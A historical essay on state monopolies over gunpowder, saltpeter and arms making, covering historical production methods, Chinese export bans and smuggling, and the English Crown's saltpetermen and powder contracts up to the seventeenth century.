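# State Monopolies over Gunpowder, Saltpeter and Arms Manufacture

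## How gunpowder was made and what a ruler could control

Rulers used state monopolies over gunpowder, saltpeter and arms manufacture to try to control who could make guns and powder. Over roughly five centuries, governments in Asia, Europe and the European colonies licensed saltpeter makers, ran powder works, banned exports and sold merchants the sole right to trade. Some rulers wanted to keep their own subjects weak and others wanted to keep foreign rivals short of ammunition, but often the first concern was having enough powder for the army. Governments now place similar controls on the chips that train artificial intelligence systems, which can be compared with the long record of the older monopolies. How people made gunpowder and where its ingredients came from determined what a ruler could hope to control.

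### The mixture

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpeter (potassium nitrate), charcoal and sulfur. *Manufacture of Gunpowder* (Baddeley, 1857), a pamphlet on the British government factory at Waltham Abbey, gave the service recipe as 75 parts saltpeter, 15 charcoal and 10 sulfur. Some continental powder works used 12.5 parts each of charcoal and sulfur. Blasting powder for mines had less saltpeter and burned more slowly.

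Charcoal is the fuel. Saltpeter supplies the oxygen, so the burning does not have to wait for air to reach the grains. Sulfur catches fire at a low temperature and works as a firelighter for the charcoal. The chemical engineer Pitt, in *The £300 Industrial Secret that Changed the World*, gives an idealized reaction:

10 KNO₃ + 8 C + 3 S → 2 K₂CO₃ + 3 K₂SO₄ + 6 CO₂ + 5 N₂

The last two products are gases. They take up far more room than the solids they came from, and the heat expands them further, which drives the ball out of the barrel. The equation calls for about 84 percent saltpeter by weight, more than working powder contained, so it simplifies the real combustion. Saltpeter still made up most of the weight of working powder.

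Saltpeter was also the hardest ingredient to get. Any country with alder or willow could make charcoal. Sulfur came from volcanic districts and metal ores. A review of David Cressy's history *Saltpeter* in Reviews in History describes charcoal and sulfur as plentiful and cheap in Tudor England, which bought its saltpeter from the continent at great expense. But sulfur could run short in wartime. According to Frey (2009), in *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain*, Europe's bulk supplies during the Napoleonic Wars came only from southern Italy and Tenerife, and the Royal Navy blockaded or secured them all. That made sulfur a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few producers that whoever controls it can deny the product to others, though for most rulers in most years saltpeter was the likelier one.

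Saltpeter was scarce in particular countries, but much less so in the world as a whole. Nitrogen makes up almost four fifths of the air but barely reacts with anything, so living things have to turn it into usable compounds, and nitrates dissolve so easily that rain carries them off. Large natural deposits form where a hot dry season follows a wet one and evaporating water leaves a crust on the soil, as in parts of India. Elsewhere people had to extract saltpeter from animal waste. Baddeley could call saltpeter an abundant product of nature in 1857 because Britain by then ruled the Indian districts that supplied it.

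### From manure to saltpeter

In 1862 Joseph LeConte, a chemistry professor in South Carolina, wrote a pamphlet, *Instructions for the Manufacture of Saltpetre*, for planters who had never made it. He listed five conditions for making saltpeter: decaying organic matter, an alkaline material such as lime or potash, moisture, free access to air, and shelter from sun and rain. *The History of Saltpeter* (2016), a series of articles on a firearms history blog, reprints most of the pamphlet.

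To produce saltpeter, the maker rammed a clay floor so that nothing would drain away. The maker then loosely piled well-rotted manure, common earth, and old mortar or wood ash on it, with enough straw and twigs to let air through. The heap stood four or five feet high and fifteen feet long, under a rough roof. Every week someone watered it with urine or dung-water and turned the surface. In the last months the heap got only plain water, because undecomposed matter interfered with the later steps. Eventually a whitish crust appeared, which the maker scraped off and stored.

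Bacteria made the nitrate in the heap, though LeConte did not know this. *Making saltpetre* (2013), by the Medieval Gunpowder Research Group, sets out the sequence. Soil bacteria break down urea, a nitrogen compound in urine, into ammonia. A second group (*Nitrosomonas*) oxidizes the ammonia to nitrite, and a third (*Nitrobacter*) oxidizes the nitrite to nitrate. The last two steps consume oxygen, so makers added straw and turned the heap to let in air. Both of those groups also need neutral or slightly alkaline surroundings, according to Smith's *Saltpetre in medieval gunpowder*. Rotting matter is acidic, so makers added lime or mortar.

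Makers next washed the nitrate out of the earth. LeConte's method was to add about half the earth's volume in water, wait twelve hours and open the bung. Half the water ran out, carrying half the saltpeter. Replacing that water and draining again removed half of what remained, so about one sixty-fourth was left after six rounds. Firewood for boiling down the liquor was expensive, so makers first passed weak liquor through fresh earth until it was dense enough to float an egg.

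That liquor held a good deal of calcium and magnesium nitrate as well as the potassium salt. Wood ash, which contains potash (potassium carbonate), converted them:

Ca(NO₃)₂ + K₂CO₃ → 2 KNO₃ + CaCO₃

The calcium carbonate sank as sludge and the potassium nitrate stayed dissolved. Smith argues that potassium nitrate would crystallize first even without the ash, but in smaller quantity. The conversion also mattered for quality, because calcium nitrate absorbs moisture from the air until it dissolves. Smith thinks traces of such salts are enough to explain why early gunpowder was so hard to keep dry.

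Boiling and cooling then separated saltpeter from common salt. Hot water dissolves several times as much saltpeter as cold water, but the solubility of common salt hardly changes, from about 36 grams per 100 milliliters at room temperature to 39 at the boil. As the liquor boiled down, common salt fell to the bottom and workers raked it out. As it cooled, saltpeter crystallized and most of the remaining common salt stayed in solution. The crude product was still 15 to 25 percent impurities, so refiners dissolved it again, used glue or blood to help skim off the scum, and let it crystallize a second time. Refiners at Waltham Abbey used to crystallize their saltpeter three times over six days. By 1857 they had reduced this to one day by stirring the cooling liquor, which produced crystals too small to trap dirty water.

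The chemistry after the heap was quick. The research group's timetable, based on Thomas Henshaw's account of 1667, runs from the first tub of earth to refined saltpeter in ten or eleven days. The heap took much longer. Fresh manure needed about a year to rot into black earth, which then needed another six to eight months to nitrify. LeConte told planters that old stable floors and cave earth would give saltpeter at once, that beds built from ready-rotted manure would take six or eight months, and that anyone starting from nothing should expect to wait eighteen months or two years. He estimated that the Prussian method took about a year and the Swedish method two.

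Modern trials support his account. In experiments that A. R. Williams published in 1975, piles of cow dung left for a year produced no nitrate, with or without lime, and neither did urine alone. Dung, soil and urine together began to produce nitrate after about six months. After eighteen months the nitrate had reached only 1.5 to 1.7 percent, and the pile without added lime did slightly better than the pile with it. The research group's own bed in Denmark held a ton of soil and pig dung. After two summers of watering, about 400 kilograms of its earth yielded only 105 grams of impure saltpeter, enough for some 140 grams of powder. The group suspected that it had used too little water, so an experienced maker would have got more.

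A government had to have saltpeter beds in place before a war began if it meant to rely on them. A state or a rebel army that lost its imports in the spring could not replace them from new beds by the autumn. It could draw on its stockpile, find another seller, or dig up earth that had already nitrified under other people's stables and barns.

### From the powder mill to the user

Refined saltpeter went to a powder mill, where workers ground the ingredients, mixed them, ran the mixture under heavy rollers, pressed it into cake, broke the cake into grains, and then dusted, glazed and dried the grains. Baddeley wanted such a factory on a river, for water power and so that boats could carry powder between stages, with the dangerous operations in detached buildings. At Waltham Abbey the floors were leather, the nails were copper, and nobody entered a building in outdoor boots. A ruler could easily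 find and inspect a works of this size. But Frey describes soldiers in sixteenth-century India buying powder from small local manufacturers, so a ruler who controlled the big mills did not necessarily control all the powder.

Guns came from a separate trade from gunpowder, with its own materials and skills, and often from private firms. One such firm, owned by the Galton family of Birmingham, became the largest gun manufacturer in Britain and a key supplier to the East India Company, according to a Quartz article on the historian Priya Satia's *Empire of Guns*. Powder and guns came together only in the hands of the user. A ruler could therefore intervene at the saltpeter works, the sulfur port, the refinery, the mill or the gunsmith's shop, or try to take the finished weapon from its owner.

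Once guns have spread through a population, control over powder can still limit what people do with them. Small Arms Survey (2010), a yearbook on the small arms trade, notes that a well-kept weapon can stay in use for decades, while a round of ammunition can be fired only once and deteriorates in storage. In 2007, Toposa and Turkana herders in the Sudanese village of Natinga fought until they had no ammunition left, then sat down to settle the dispute by talking. An earlier edition, Small Arms Survey (2005), describes soldiers who threw working guns into the Ubangi River because they had no ammunition for them. These examples involve modern cartridges, but the same reasoning applies to black powder.

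Two things weaken that control. First, powder spoiled only partly, and how much depended on storage. Baddeley thought that carefully made powder deteriorated little and that damp powder could go back to the drying stove, though he would trust it only for salutes, blank charges and bursting shells. He also thought that nearly all the saltpeter could be recovered from ruined powder, and that it was worth a third to a half of the powder's original value. Recovering it required a refinery, which favored governments over villagers. Second, some users need very little powder. An army in battle uses up its stock quickly, but a farmer who fires at wild boar a few times a year can make a small keg last a long time, so a shortage that cripples a rebellion may barely affect him.

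### Kinds of control

*Production control* uses rules or ownership to decide who may make a weapon or its inputs, and who may buy them from the maker. Mughal officials, for example, required saltpeter buyers to obtain a license. *Possession control* decides who may own or carry a weapon. A British act of 1716 forbade people in much of the Scottish Highlands to keep or carry guns and swords without authorization, regardless of who had made them.

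Production control is *internal control* when it targets a ruler's own subjects, as when the East India Company treated unlicensed saltpeter makers in its Indian territories as smugglers. It is *external denial* when it targets foreign states, or rebels who depend on imports, as when Ming China banned the export of saltpeter. One measure can do both, since requiring buyers to have a license shuts out foreign merchants as well as local rebels. But a kingdom might keep saltpeter from its enemies while its own countryside stayed full of muskets, so evidence that external denial worked does not show that internal control did.

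### Cost, skill, manpower and supply

Historians have mostly explained the link between gunpowder and state power through money. The "military revolution" thesis of Michael Roberts and Geoffrey Parker holds that gunpowder made war much more expensive in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Nobles and towns could not afford cannon, large standing armies and the low, thick-walled fortresses that could withstand bombardment. States could, and so came to monopolize force. Parker also traced European dominance overseas to the same changes. Critics have questioned whether a change spread over several centuries should be called a revolution.

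Frey objects that this literature contains very little about where the powder came from. He argues that it concentrates on state finance and neglects the merchants who financed and procured the raw materials. Cressy makes a similar complaint about military historians. Frey points out that soldiers in the Duke of Marlborough's day, around 1700, carried enough ammunition for fifteen or twenty minutes of slow fire, whereas well-supplied troops in the 1770s and 1780s could fire heavily for hours, although the effective range of their weapons had not changed. He therefore dates the real military revolution to the years between 1748 and 1793, when Indian saltpeter reached Europe in large quantities.

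A defender of Roberts and Parker could treat saltpeter as just one more expense, but only where someone was willing to sell it. A ruler with plenty of money and no seller had to wait for saltpeter heaps to ripen, which is the situation Frey has in mind. His figure of 37,146 tons of powder used by Prussia in the Seven Years' War is very hard to believe. It comes to over 5,000 tons a year, which would have taken some 4,000 tons of saltpeter annually, close to the total that European ships were carrying out of India in the 1770s by his own estimate. His argument does not depend on this figure, and he offers supply as a partial explanation alongside finance and administration.

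At least four factors could explain who ends up holding armed power. Roberts and Parker stress cost, and Frey points to supply. The third factor is skill. Nader Shah of Persia bought ships from the English East India Company in the 1730s to build a navy, but he could not find reliable, skilled crews, and in 1740 his crews mutinied and killed their admiral. The fourth is manpower. Sher Shah, who ruled northern India from 1540 to 1545, raised a large force of peasants with matchlocks, guns that fired by touching a burning cord to the powder. Paying for so many men required tax collectors, so manpower and cost are not fully separate.

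The explanations imply different effects for a monopoly. If cost is decisive, poor subjects will be outgunned even in a free market for powder, and licensing adds little. If skill is decisive, a ruler gains more by keeping drill sergeants and gunners away from rivals than by hoarding saltpeter. If manpower is decisive, a large revolt may win even if it is badly supplied. Cutting off powder should change the outcome by itself only if supply is decisive. A disarmed peasantry under a saltpeter monopoly is therefore weak evidence that the monopoly worked, unless there is reason to think the same peasants would have been dangerous with powder.

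Cossart (2024), in *Contractor states and globalization of the market for naval artillery technology*, draws on recent "contractor state" research, which treats early modern governments mainly as customers rather than manufacturers. These governments ran some arsenals, state works that made or stored weapons and powder, but they bought much of what they fought with from private businesses, often foreign ones. Spain imported cannon from British and French firms. More than half the ships in its Armada of 1588 were merchant vessels that royal officials had requisitioned.

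Demand for cast-iron cannon came first from private buyers. The guns cost a third or a quarter as much as bronze ones, and merchant shipowners bought them even though navies distrusted them as liable to burst. The Weald, in southeast England, had one founder casting iron guns in 1546 and about ten masters with nineteen furnaces by the 1570s. When Spain seized 47 northern merchant ships in 1585, officials counted 422 guns aboard, over nine tenths of them cast iron. Traders routinely carried heavy artillery, which is supposed to have been affordable only to states.

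Cossart, who studies naval guns between 1500 and 1750, finds that states tightened their control over military resources later on. Powder followed a similar mixed pattern even in the nineteenth century. Waltham Abbey sent private merchants a sample of its own powder each year and rejected any lot whose range in a test mortar fell more than a twentieth short. A government could thus set the standard and be the main customer without owning the mill. Some rulers preferred a monopoly farm, a contract that sold one merchant the sole right to make or trade a good for a set time. This brought in revenue but left daily control to a merchant seeking profit.

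Whether any of these arrangements disarmed people depends on how much of the supply the ruler actually controlled, how people could get around the control, and what arms they actually held. A monopoly over imports does little where every village can boil its own saltpeter, and controlling saltpeter is less effective if finished powder comes in by sea. People could get around controls by smuggling or by substitution, which means replacing a denied input with a different source or material, or using it more sparingly. Substitution tends to get easier the longer a denial lasts. Counts of the guns that officials registered, seized or found in storerooms are better evidence of what people held than the wording of a decree, though they miss whatever the owners managed to hide.

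## China: state arsenals and bans on the saltpeter trade

Chinese governments were making gunpowder weapons in state workshops by the eleventh century, about two hundred years before gunpowder reached Europe. They also restricted the trade in saltpeter and sulfur, at first mainly to keep the ingredients from hostile neighbors and later also from smugglers, pirates and rebels.

### Song factories and border bans

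The Song dynasty (960–1276) at first publicized gunpowder weapons. When a militiaman named Shi Pu showed officials his fireballs and gunpowder arrows in 1002, the court ordered a team to print the designs and distribute them throughout the country. During the eleventh century the court became more secretive and concentrated production in large works at Kaifeng, the capital. Song Minqiu, a writer who died in 1079, listed a gunpowder factory among the departments of the arsenal administration. Those in charge learned the procedures by heart and could not show the text to outsiders. In 1083 the court sent 100,000 gunpowder arrows to one garrison and 250,000 to another.

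Histories of gunpowder often say that the Song banned private dealing in saltpeter and sulfur in 1067 and 1076. The historian Tonio Andrade cites a decree of 1073, which forbade all subjects to trade either substance across the border with the Liao, a rival state to the north. The wording of these orders matters more than their exact dates. The decree of 1073 was external denial and did not forbid trade inside Song territory. The order of 1067, as historians usually report it, also concerned sales to foreigners, in two northern provinces. Only the order of 1076 is supposed to have covered private dealing in general, which would make it internal control too. The Song had good reason to worry about the border. The decree is some of the best evidence that the Liao wanted gunpowder, since there are few other signs of it among them.

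The bans did not keep gunpowder from the next enemy. The Jurchen people of Manchuria founded the Jin dynasty, overthrew the Liao and besieged Kaifeng in 1126, where the defenders threw explosive bombs at them. The Jin withdrew in return for a ransom, but returned several months later with gunpowder bombs made by captured Song artisans. When the city fell, they took 20,000 fire arrows from its stores. They also conquered the northern provinces where the Song had tried to stop saltpeter at the border. By the 1220s the Jin were using iron-cased bombs against Song cities. Concentrating the workshops in one city had made them easier to supervise, but it also allowed an enemy to capture much of the industry in a single siege.

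### How the Ming made guns

Guns spread through China under the Mongol Yuan dynasty (1276–1368), and the Yuan government did not keep them from its enemies. In the 1350s and 1360s, rebel leaders used firearms against each other as they fought for control of the country. One of them, Zhu Yuanzhang, brought 2,400 large and small cannon to the siege of Suzhou in 1366. Two years later he founded the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and took the reign name Hongwu.

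The Hongwu emperor set up two central offices for making guns. The Bureau of Armaments had a quota of 3,000 hand-held bronze guns and 3,000 signal cannon every three years, along with ammunition and ramrods. The Armory Bureau made heavier pieces with names such as "great general" and "gate-seizing general." Nobody knows how closely output followed these quotas, but they were too small to arm the Ming forces on their own. By 1380 the army had around 130,000 gunners, and at 1,000 hand guns a year the Bureau of Armaments would have needed 130 years to supply them all.

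The rest must have come from older stocks and from workshops outside the two bureaus. When war broke out on the southwestern frontier in the 1380s, for example, the court ordered the general Mu Ying to produce a couple of thousand hand cannons. Robinson (2017), in *Why Military Institutions Matter for Ming History*, describes arms production as standardized and state-supervised but working at several levels, and notes that Western European states were only beginning to reach that capacity in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The stocks became very large. After the Mongols destroyed a Ming army at Tumu in 1449, officials picked up 30,000 abandoned firearms nearby, equal to thirty years of the Bureau of Armaments' quota for hand guns, along with 1,800 containers of gunpowder.

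Labor for this system came largely from hereditary obligation. Military households had to supply one able-bodied man for service at all times, and officials kept files on each soldier's postings, promotions and conduct in battle. According to Robinson, these households commonly made up 10 to 20 percent of all registered households, and in some places more than half. The state also registered craftsmen, some of whom owed it periodic service while others worked for it permanently. In *State and Crafts in the Qing Dynasty (1644-1911)*, Moll-Murata tabulates the shifts that builders owed under regulations of 1393 and the posts for resident artisans in Peking in 1567.

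Many early Ming guns carry inscriptions. A bowl-mouthed bronze gun of 1372, about 36 centimeters long and weighing nearly 16 kilograms, bears the name of a naval unit, a serial number, its weight, its date and the government mint that cast it. An inspector could use marks like these to check a unit's guns against its records, or to trace where a gun had come from if it turned up in the wrong hands.

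State control of manufacture seems to have weakened over time. The historian Peter Lorge finds that private artisans took over most gun production during the Ming dynasty. The government still set specifications and bought the guns, so its role was closer to that of a dominant customer than a sole manufacturer.

### What private people could own

The Ming used a ban on private ownership, rather than control of the workshops, to keep guns from the population. The 1397 version of the Great Ming Code forbade private people to own armor, shields, fire tubes, cannon or military banners. The penalty for owning one forbidden item was eighty strokes of the heavy stick, and it rose with each further item. The penalty for making them was one degree heavier. The same article allowed bows, arrows, spears, swords, crossbows, fishing forks and pitchforks.

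China therefore restricted both the manufacture and the possession of the same weapons at the same time. A Ming village may have had no guns because of the arsenal system, because villagers feared a beating for owning one, or because farmers could legally keep crossbows instead. This makes China a poor test of whether a government can control manufacture without restricting ownership.

The rules also did not give the state a monopoly of force in daily life. Robinson quotes the prefect of Luanzhou, in the north, who complained that soldiers from nearby garrisons bullied ordinary people with spears and swords and banded together to resist arrest. Civilians who owed taxes or had committed crimes hid in the military camps. Robinson warns that civil officials who wrote such complaints were not neutral, because they wanted more authority over the army. But well over a million soldiers lived among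 civilians, so many of the people who could defy a magistrate already had government weapons.

From the middle of the sixteenth century, civilians also used matchlock muskets, a type of gun introduced from abroad. By then, the weapons people had no longer conformed to the prohibition in the code.

### The ban on exporting saltpeter

Sun Laichen's *Saltpetre Trade and Warfare in Early Modern Asia* (2013) reports that no country in the early modern world had enough of both saltpeter and sulfur for its wars, so each had to get at least one of them by trade. China had plenty of saltpeter but little readily usable sulfur. Japan had abundant sulfur, especially in and around the southern island of Kyushu. This made sulfur a potentially very profitable cargo for the Ryukyu Islands, which lie between the two countries, according to a passage by the historian Gregory Smits reprinted in Far Outliers'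 *Ryukyu Exports to Ming China* (2025). Ming China was therefore trying to withhold saltpeter while depending on foreigners for sulfur.

Frey dates the Ming ban on saltpeter exports to 1515. Portuguese records show that saltpeter was leaving China just before then. In 1514 the merchant Álvares returned from the Chinese coast to Malacca, the port on the Malay Peninsula that Portugal had conquered three years earlier. Zhang Tingmao (2005) reports that Portuguese officials there, writing about the voyage in early 1515, singled out sulfur and saltpeter among the goods from China, along with silk, musk and porcelain. Sulfur is an odd export for a country that was short of it, though Chinese merchants may have been reselling sulfur from Japan or Ryukyu.

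A ban in 1515 would make sense as a response to this new customer, but the Portuguese letter cannot confirm the date, and the ban may not date from a single year. The code of 1397 already prescribed strangulation for anyone who took weapons out of the country, so an order about saltpeter would have extended an old prohibition on exporting weapons to one of the ingredients of gunpowder. Ming governments often made law this way, leaving the code unchanged and supplementing it with collections of precedents, including a major one in 1500 and a revised edition in 1555.

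The Ming had most reason to keep saltpeter from Japan. Pirates based partly there were raiding the Chinese coast, and Japanese warlords were fighting civil wars with growing numbers of matchlocks. Zheng Shungong, a Chinese visitor to Japan in 1555–57 whom Sun quotes, wrote that the country produced no saltpeter and got it through illegal trade with nearby China and purchases from distant Siam (now Thailand). So Chinese saltpeter was still reaching Japan about forty years after Frey's date. Zheng's claim that Japan produced none cannot be true of the whole period, because Sun also mentions research on saltpeter refining in Japan and Korea.

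Siam was mainly an alternative supplier. In 1608 and 1610 Tokugawa Ieyasu, the founder of Japan's last line of shoguns, wrote to the king of Siam to praise the quality of Siamese saltpeter and ask for more of it and for guns. He wrote that he wanted them "more than gold brocade." Japanese merchant ships had begun visiting mainland Southeast Asia in the 1590s, so by Ieyasu's time Japan had a regular route to a seller the Ming did not control.

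The Spanish colony on Luzon, in the Philippines, relied on munitions from China. It ran short around 1593, when shipments fell sharply because Ming armies were fighting in Korea against the Japanese, who had invaded in 1592. The colony's earlier reliance on these shipments implies that the export ban had not worked, although this is only indirect evidence about saltpeter, since some of the munitions may have been lead or finished arms. The episode also suggests that the Ming army's own needs could reduce exports more abruptly than decades of prohibition had.

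The ban probably made saltpeter more expensive in Japan, and sailing to Siam for it was also expensive. But Japan did not run out of gunpowder. Its armies fought with matchlocks through the second half of the sixteenth century and took large numbers of them to Korea. The ban failed because Japan could buy saltpeter elsewhere and because China could not police its own coast.

From 1550 to 1567, the Ming rigorously enforced a general ban on private sea trade. Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, find that pirate attacks rose as a result. The rise was 1.3 times greater in coastal prefectures better suited to silk production, which they use as a measure of how much trade a place stood to lose. Their data cover the whole ban, so they cannot isolate the effect of restricting saltpeter. But merchants who could no longer trade legally had a reason to arm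 themselves, and they already had ships and foreign contacts. Strict enforcement therefore increased demand for weapons among the people the government was trying to keep unarmed.

### Saltpeter smuggling under the Qing

The Qing dynasty (1644–1911) restricted saltpeter and sulfur. For most of the period, civil and military officials limited production and controlled purchases. An illegal trade developed alongside this system, and its long history in the south is the subject of Greatrex's *The Illegal Trade in Saltpetre in Southern China in the Eighteenth and Early Nineteenth Centuries* (2018).

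Saltpeter was easy to hide. Villagers could make it with simple equipment, and its white crystals could pass for common salt. Firecracker workshops and pharmacies also dealt in it, so a sack of saltpeter was not in itself proof of a crime. Around Hong Kong in the nineteenth century, smugglers moved saltpeter and munitions the same way they moved opium, hiding them in trading vessels or carrying them at night in small boats across a strait that was only half a mile wide in places.

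Some private producers went on to make gunpowder and firearms. Taniguchi Kikuo's *On the Private Manufacture and Sale of Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mid-Qing* shows that civilians made and stored both in this period, although the state was supposed to control them strictly. Controls on saltpeter had evidently not made private manufacture of these goods impossible.

From about 1890 two southwestern provinces, first Guizhou and then Sichuan, tried legalizing the trade. Lü Xingbang reconstructs the change in *Turning Private into Official*, using the archives of Nanbu, a county in Sichuan. Foreign saltpeter and sulfur were coming in, the court wanted money, and provinces increasingly had to raise their own funds. The two provinces obtained permission for commercial mining and sale of saltpeter and sulfur, which were both restricted. Government bureaus moved the goods and licensed merchants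 sold them through official shops, an arrangement somewhat like a monopoly farm.

The reform raised less money than officials had hoped, because the local market was small and the government held prices down. It was more effective against smuggling. The official shops lost money whenever someone bought elsewhere, so they pressed for enforcement, and anti-smuggling actions increased. Lü finds that firecracker makers, pharmacies and poor villagers became less willing and less able to take part in the illegal trade. But false accusations of smuggling also multiplied and disturbed local life. The contract merchants had influence but made little profit, the army posts lost their share of the business, and the county magistrate's office grew wary of the whole policy. Lü concludes that the losses outweighed the gains. Still, the Nanbu case is unusual in Chinese history because the controls reduced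 smuggling, though only after someone local had a financial interest in catching smugglers.

### Pirates, rebels and the quality of Chinese guns

Sixteenth-century pirates and smugglers seem to have had enough powder, and for a time some had newer guns than the imperial army. Japanese pirates brought matchlocks to the Chinese coast by the end of the 1540s, a few years after the Japanese had copied them from the Portuguese. In 1548–49 the Ming official Zhu Wan captured matchlocks from a multinational band of smugglers, and the army then adopted the weapon.

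A ban on private manufacture did not stop rebels from arming themselves in other ways. Chinese civil wars usually split the army or began among men who had served in it, and both sides then drew on government stocks. Controlling production therefore offered little protection against large rebellions once troops changed sides. When the Hongwu emperor's death led to a war over the succession, the rival armies had equally powerful firearms. Li Zicheng, the rebel who took Beijing in 1644, was a former soldier. The arsenal system may have made small local risings less dangerous, since a few hundred farmers could not easily get cannon. This effect is hard to measure because risings that fail early leave little evidence.

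Some historians think that state manufacture also lowered the quality of Chinese guns. Europeans had overtaken the Chinese in gun design by the early sixteenth century, and Ming founders began copying Portuguese cannon in the 1520s. Stephen Morillo attributes the difference to economics, since private European makers competed with one another while Chinese workshops built to government specifications. Lorge accepts that specifications were common in China but points out that the timing does not fit. The true gun first appeared under the Song, when the government did all the manufacturing, and innovation slowed under the Ming, when private artisans did most of the work.

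Kenneth Chase offers a different explanation, that guns were of little use against China's main enemies, the mounted nomads of the steppe. Andrade doubts this because Ming commanders valued guns highly on the northern frontier. In 1428 an imperial force of 3,000 fired on a Mongol force of about the same size and killed more than half of it. Andrade's own explanation is partly that Chinese city walls were so thick that there was little reward for building the huge siege guns Europeans developed. The walls of major Ming cities were ten to twenty meters thick at the base, whereas medieval European walls were often about two. The 2,400 cannon at Suzhou failed to breach the city's walls.

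The other part concerns peace. Andrade argues that states improved their guns when they had to fight well-armed rivals, and that China fell behind during two long periods when it seldom had to, from the mid-fifteenth century to the mid-sixteenth and from the mid-eighteenth century to the Opium War of 1839. Events between those periods support his argument. Once serious fighting resumed, the Ming government adopted foreign designs quickly. By the end of the sixteenth century it was ordering more firearms than bows, and around 1642 Chinese founders were combining iron and bronze in cannon that had the best qualities of both metals. State purchasing and specifications did not prevent these improvements.

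The second peace was only partial. Taniguchi finds a general trend toward smaller forces from the 1720s to the Opium War, but also heavy, organized use of gunpowder in the Qianlong emperor's campaigns later in the eighteenth century. Most of those campaigns took place on the frontiers against opponents with weaker artillery, so they used a great deal of powder but gave the Qing little reason to improve their gun designs. The Qing army still used matchlocks at the end of the nineteenth century.

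The effects of peace and state control are also hard to separate. A government without well-armed rivals can restrict gunmakers with less risk, and makers without competing customers have less reason to experiment. The Ming record between 1550 and 1644 suggests that war could overcome whatever slowing effect the controls had. Under the Qing, peace and state control lasted together for so long that the Chinese evidence alone cannot show how much each contributed.

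## England: the Crown's saltpetermen, 1515 to 1660

Unlike Ming China, which had plenty of saltpeter and tried to keep it from leaving the country, Tudor England had very little, so the Crown's first concern was to find some. Henry VIII needed powder for armies on the continent, for forts and for a growing navy, and he relied on imports. In 1515 he commissioned a German, Hans Wolf, to gather saltpeter wherever he could find it in England. His work made little difference. When Elizabeth I became queen in 1558, as much as 90 percent of England's saltpeter still came from abroad, according to David Cressy's figures, reported in Reviews in History.

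Imports depended on the goodwill of foreign rulers. Malden's *A History of Surrey* (1905) describes a consignment of powder, saltpeter and sulfur that Mary I's officials could ship, probably from Antwerp, only with a license from her husband, the king of Spain. Elizabeth, her Protestant successor, could expect less help from him.

In 1561 Elizabeth agreed to pay a German captain, Gerrard Honrick, £300 to teach her subjects to make saltpeter in artificial beds. Germans had managed such beds since the late fourteenth century, but the English never adopted them. The Privy Council, the queen's ministers, considered elaborate schemes for central works but instead licensed men known as saltpetermen to dig up earth that had already ripened under other people's animals. The saltpetermen did not have to wait a year or two for a new bed to ripen, and the owners of the stables bore much of the cost.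 By the end of Elizabeth's reign in 1603, they were supplying up to half of the kingdom's annual needs.

Malden thought that the government wanted above all to escape dependence on foreign princes. Morris (2000), in *The Role of the Government in the Import Substitution of Sailcloth, Cordage*, puts more weight on money. Saltpeter made up 71 percent of the cost of English powder in an official estimate of 1564, so cheap powder required cheap saltpeter. The merchants who were to oversee Honrick's teaching had to sell at the Antwerp price or a penny a pound below the English one, and they would lose their monopoly if the scheme did not prove profitable within a year. At a penny a pound, the Crown would recover its £300 after 30 lasts. (A last of powder was 24 barrels of 100 pounds each.)

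The Crown kept its saltpetermen digging even though imports cost less, which suggests that it still valued having a source at home. By 1636 merchants were bringing saltpeter from the Barbary coast of North Africa at 45 shillings a hundredweight, while an English maker reportedly spent 75 shillings to produce the same amount.

### Digging under other people's floors

A saltpeterman's commission required everyone to let him dig in dovecotes, barns, stables, outhouses and the empty parts of cellars and warehouses. He had to stay out of the rest of any inhabited house, level the ground when he finished and rebuild at his own expense whatever he had pulled down. Local justices of the peace settled disputes. He usually could not return to the same spot for about four years.

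Dovecotes had some of the best earth, because droppings collected there under a roof. John Evelyn, whose family made the Crown's powder in Surrey, called them "the chiefest nurses of saltpetre" when he and his partners bid for a new patent in 1604. They offered to work in dovecotes for only half an hour a day, to avoid disturbing the pigeons, and to pay for any birds or eggs the owner lost. Charles I's proclamation of 1625 allowed two hours a day. It also forbade owners to cover the floors of dovecotes and stables with stone, brick or boards, so that saltpeter would go on forming in them.

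From the early 1620s royal commissioners divided the kingdom into districts, usually of two or more counties, appointed saltpetermen to each and set a weekly quota. In 1630 the quotas ranged from one hundredweight to ten. Cart owners had to carry the saltpeter and powder at a fixed rate, at first fourpence a mile. The men of Kingston, in Surrey, complained that the saltpetermen paid them for only seven miles of an eighteen-mile journey, then deducted another eighteen pence per load.

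The Crown claimed all these powers under the royal prerogative, the authority the monarch could exercise without Parliament. Malden found no reference to saltpeter production in any statute before 1641. A memorandum written in 1600, apparently for the minister Sir Robert Cecil, mentioned discontent in Parliament because the diggers had started digging on the land of wealthier people, which they had previously left alone.

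In 1606 opponents challenged the legality of the digging at a good moment, since James I was at peace and was disposing of surplus powder. The judges nevertheless upheld the practice. According to the lawyer Sir Edward Coke's report of their opinion, the king could take saltpeter because the defense of the realm required gunpowder, but his men could not dig up the floor of a dwelling or weaken the walls of any building. They also had to work between sunrise and sunset and leave the place as useful to its owner as they had found it. Some of these limits were already in the saltpetermen's patents, so the ruling changed the daily work less than it might seem. But it gave owners a legal standard to appeal to and the Crown a judicial opinion supporting its right of entry.

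### The powder makers

Before the Spanish Armada of 1588, the Crown bought powder from makers and merchants. According to the memorandum of 1600, English makers had never delivered more than 20 or 30 lasts to the royal stores, and the fleet that fought the Armada ran short. In January 1589 the queen licensed George Evelyn, his son John and Richard Hill to dig for saltpeter in most of England and in Ireland and to make it into powder for her. By 1600 John Evelyn and his partners were delivering 100 lasts a year at sevenpence a pound, compared with the twelvepence the government had paid for foreign powder in 1595. In 1602 the partners had so much left over that officials recommended letting the Dutch buy some.

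The Crown controlled production closely under the contract of 1621. Evelyn had to buy all the saltpeter that the licensed men made, at a little over 63 shillings a hundredweight, while a government clerk recorded each delivery. He then refined it twice and made powder to a set recipe. He owed the Tower of London 80 lasts a year. If he received too little saltpeter to make 120 lasts, the Crown took two thirds of his output and he could normally sell the rest to private customers. They paid at most tenpence a pound, and the Ordnance Office, which bought and stored the Crown's munitions, tested the powder first.

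An earlier arrangement had been closer to a monopoly farm. In 1607 James gave the patent to the Earl of Worcester, his master of the horse, who probably did not run a mill himself. Morris suspects the earl paid the Evelyns their old rate of sevenpence and kept the extra penny or two the Crown paid him. The saltpetermen also paid Worcester ten shillings on every hundredweight.

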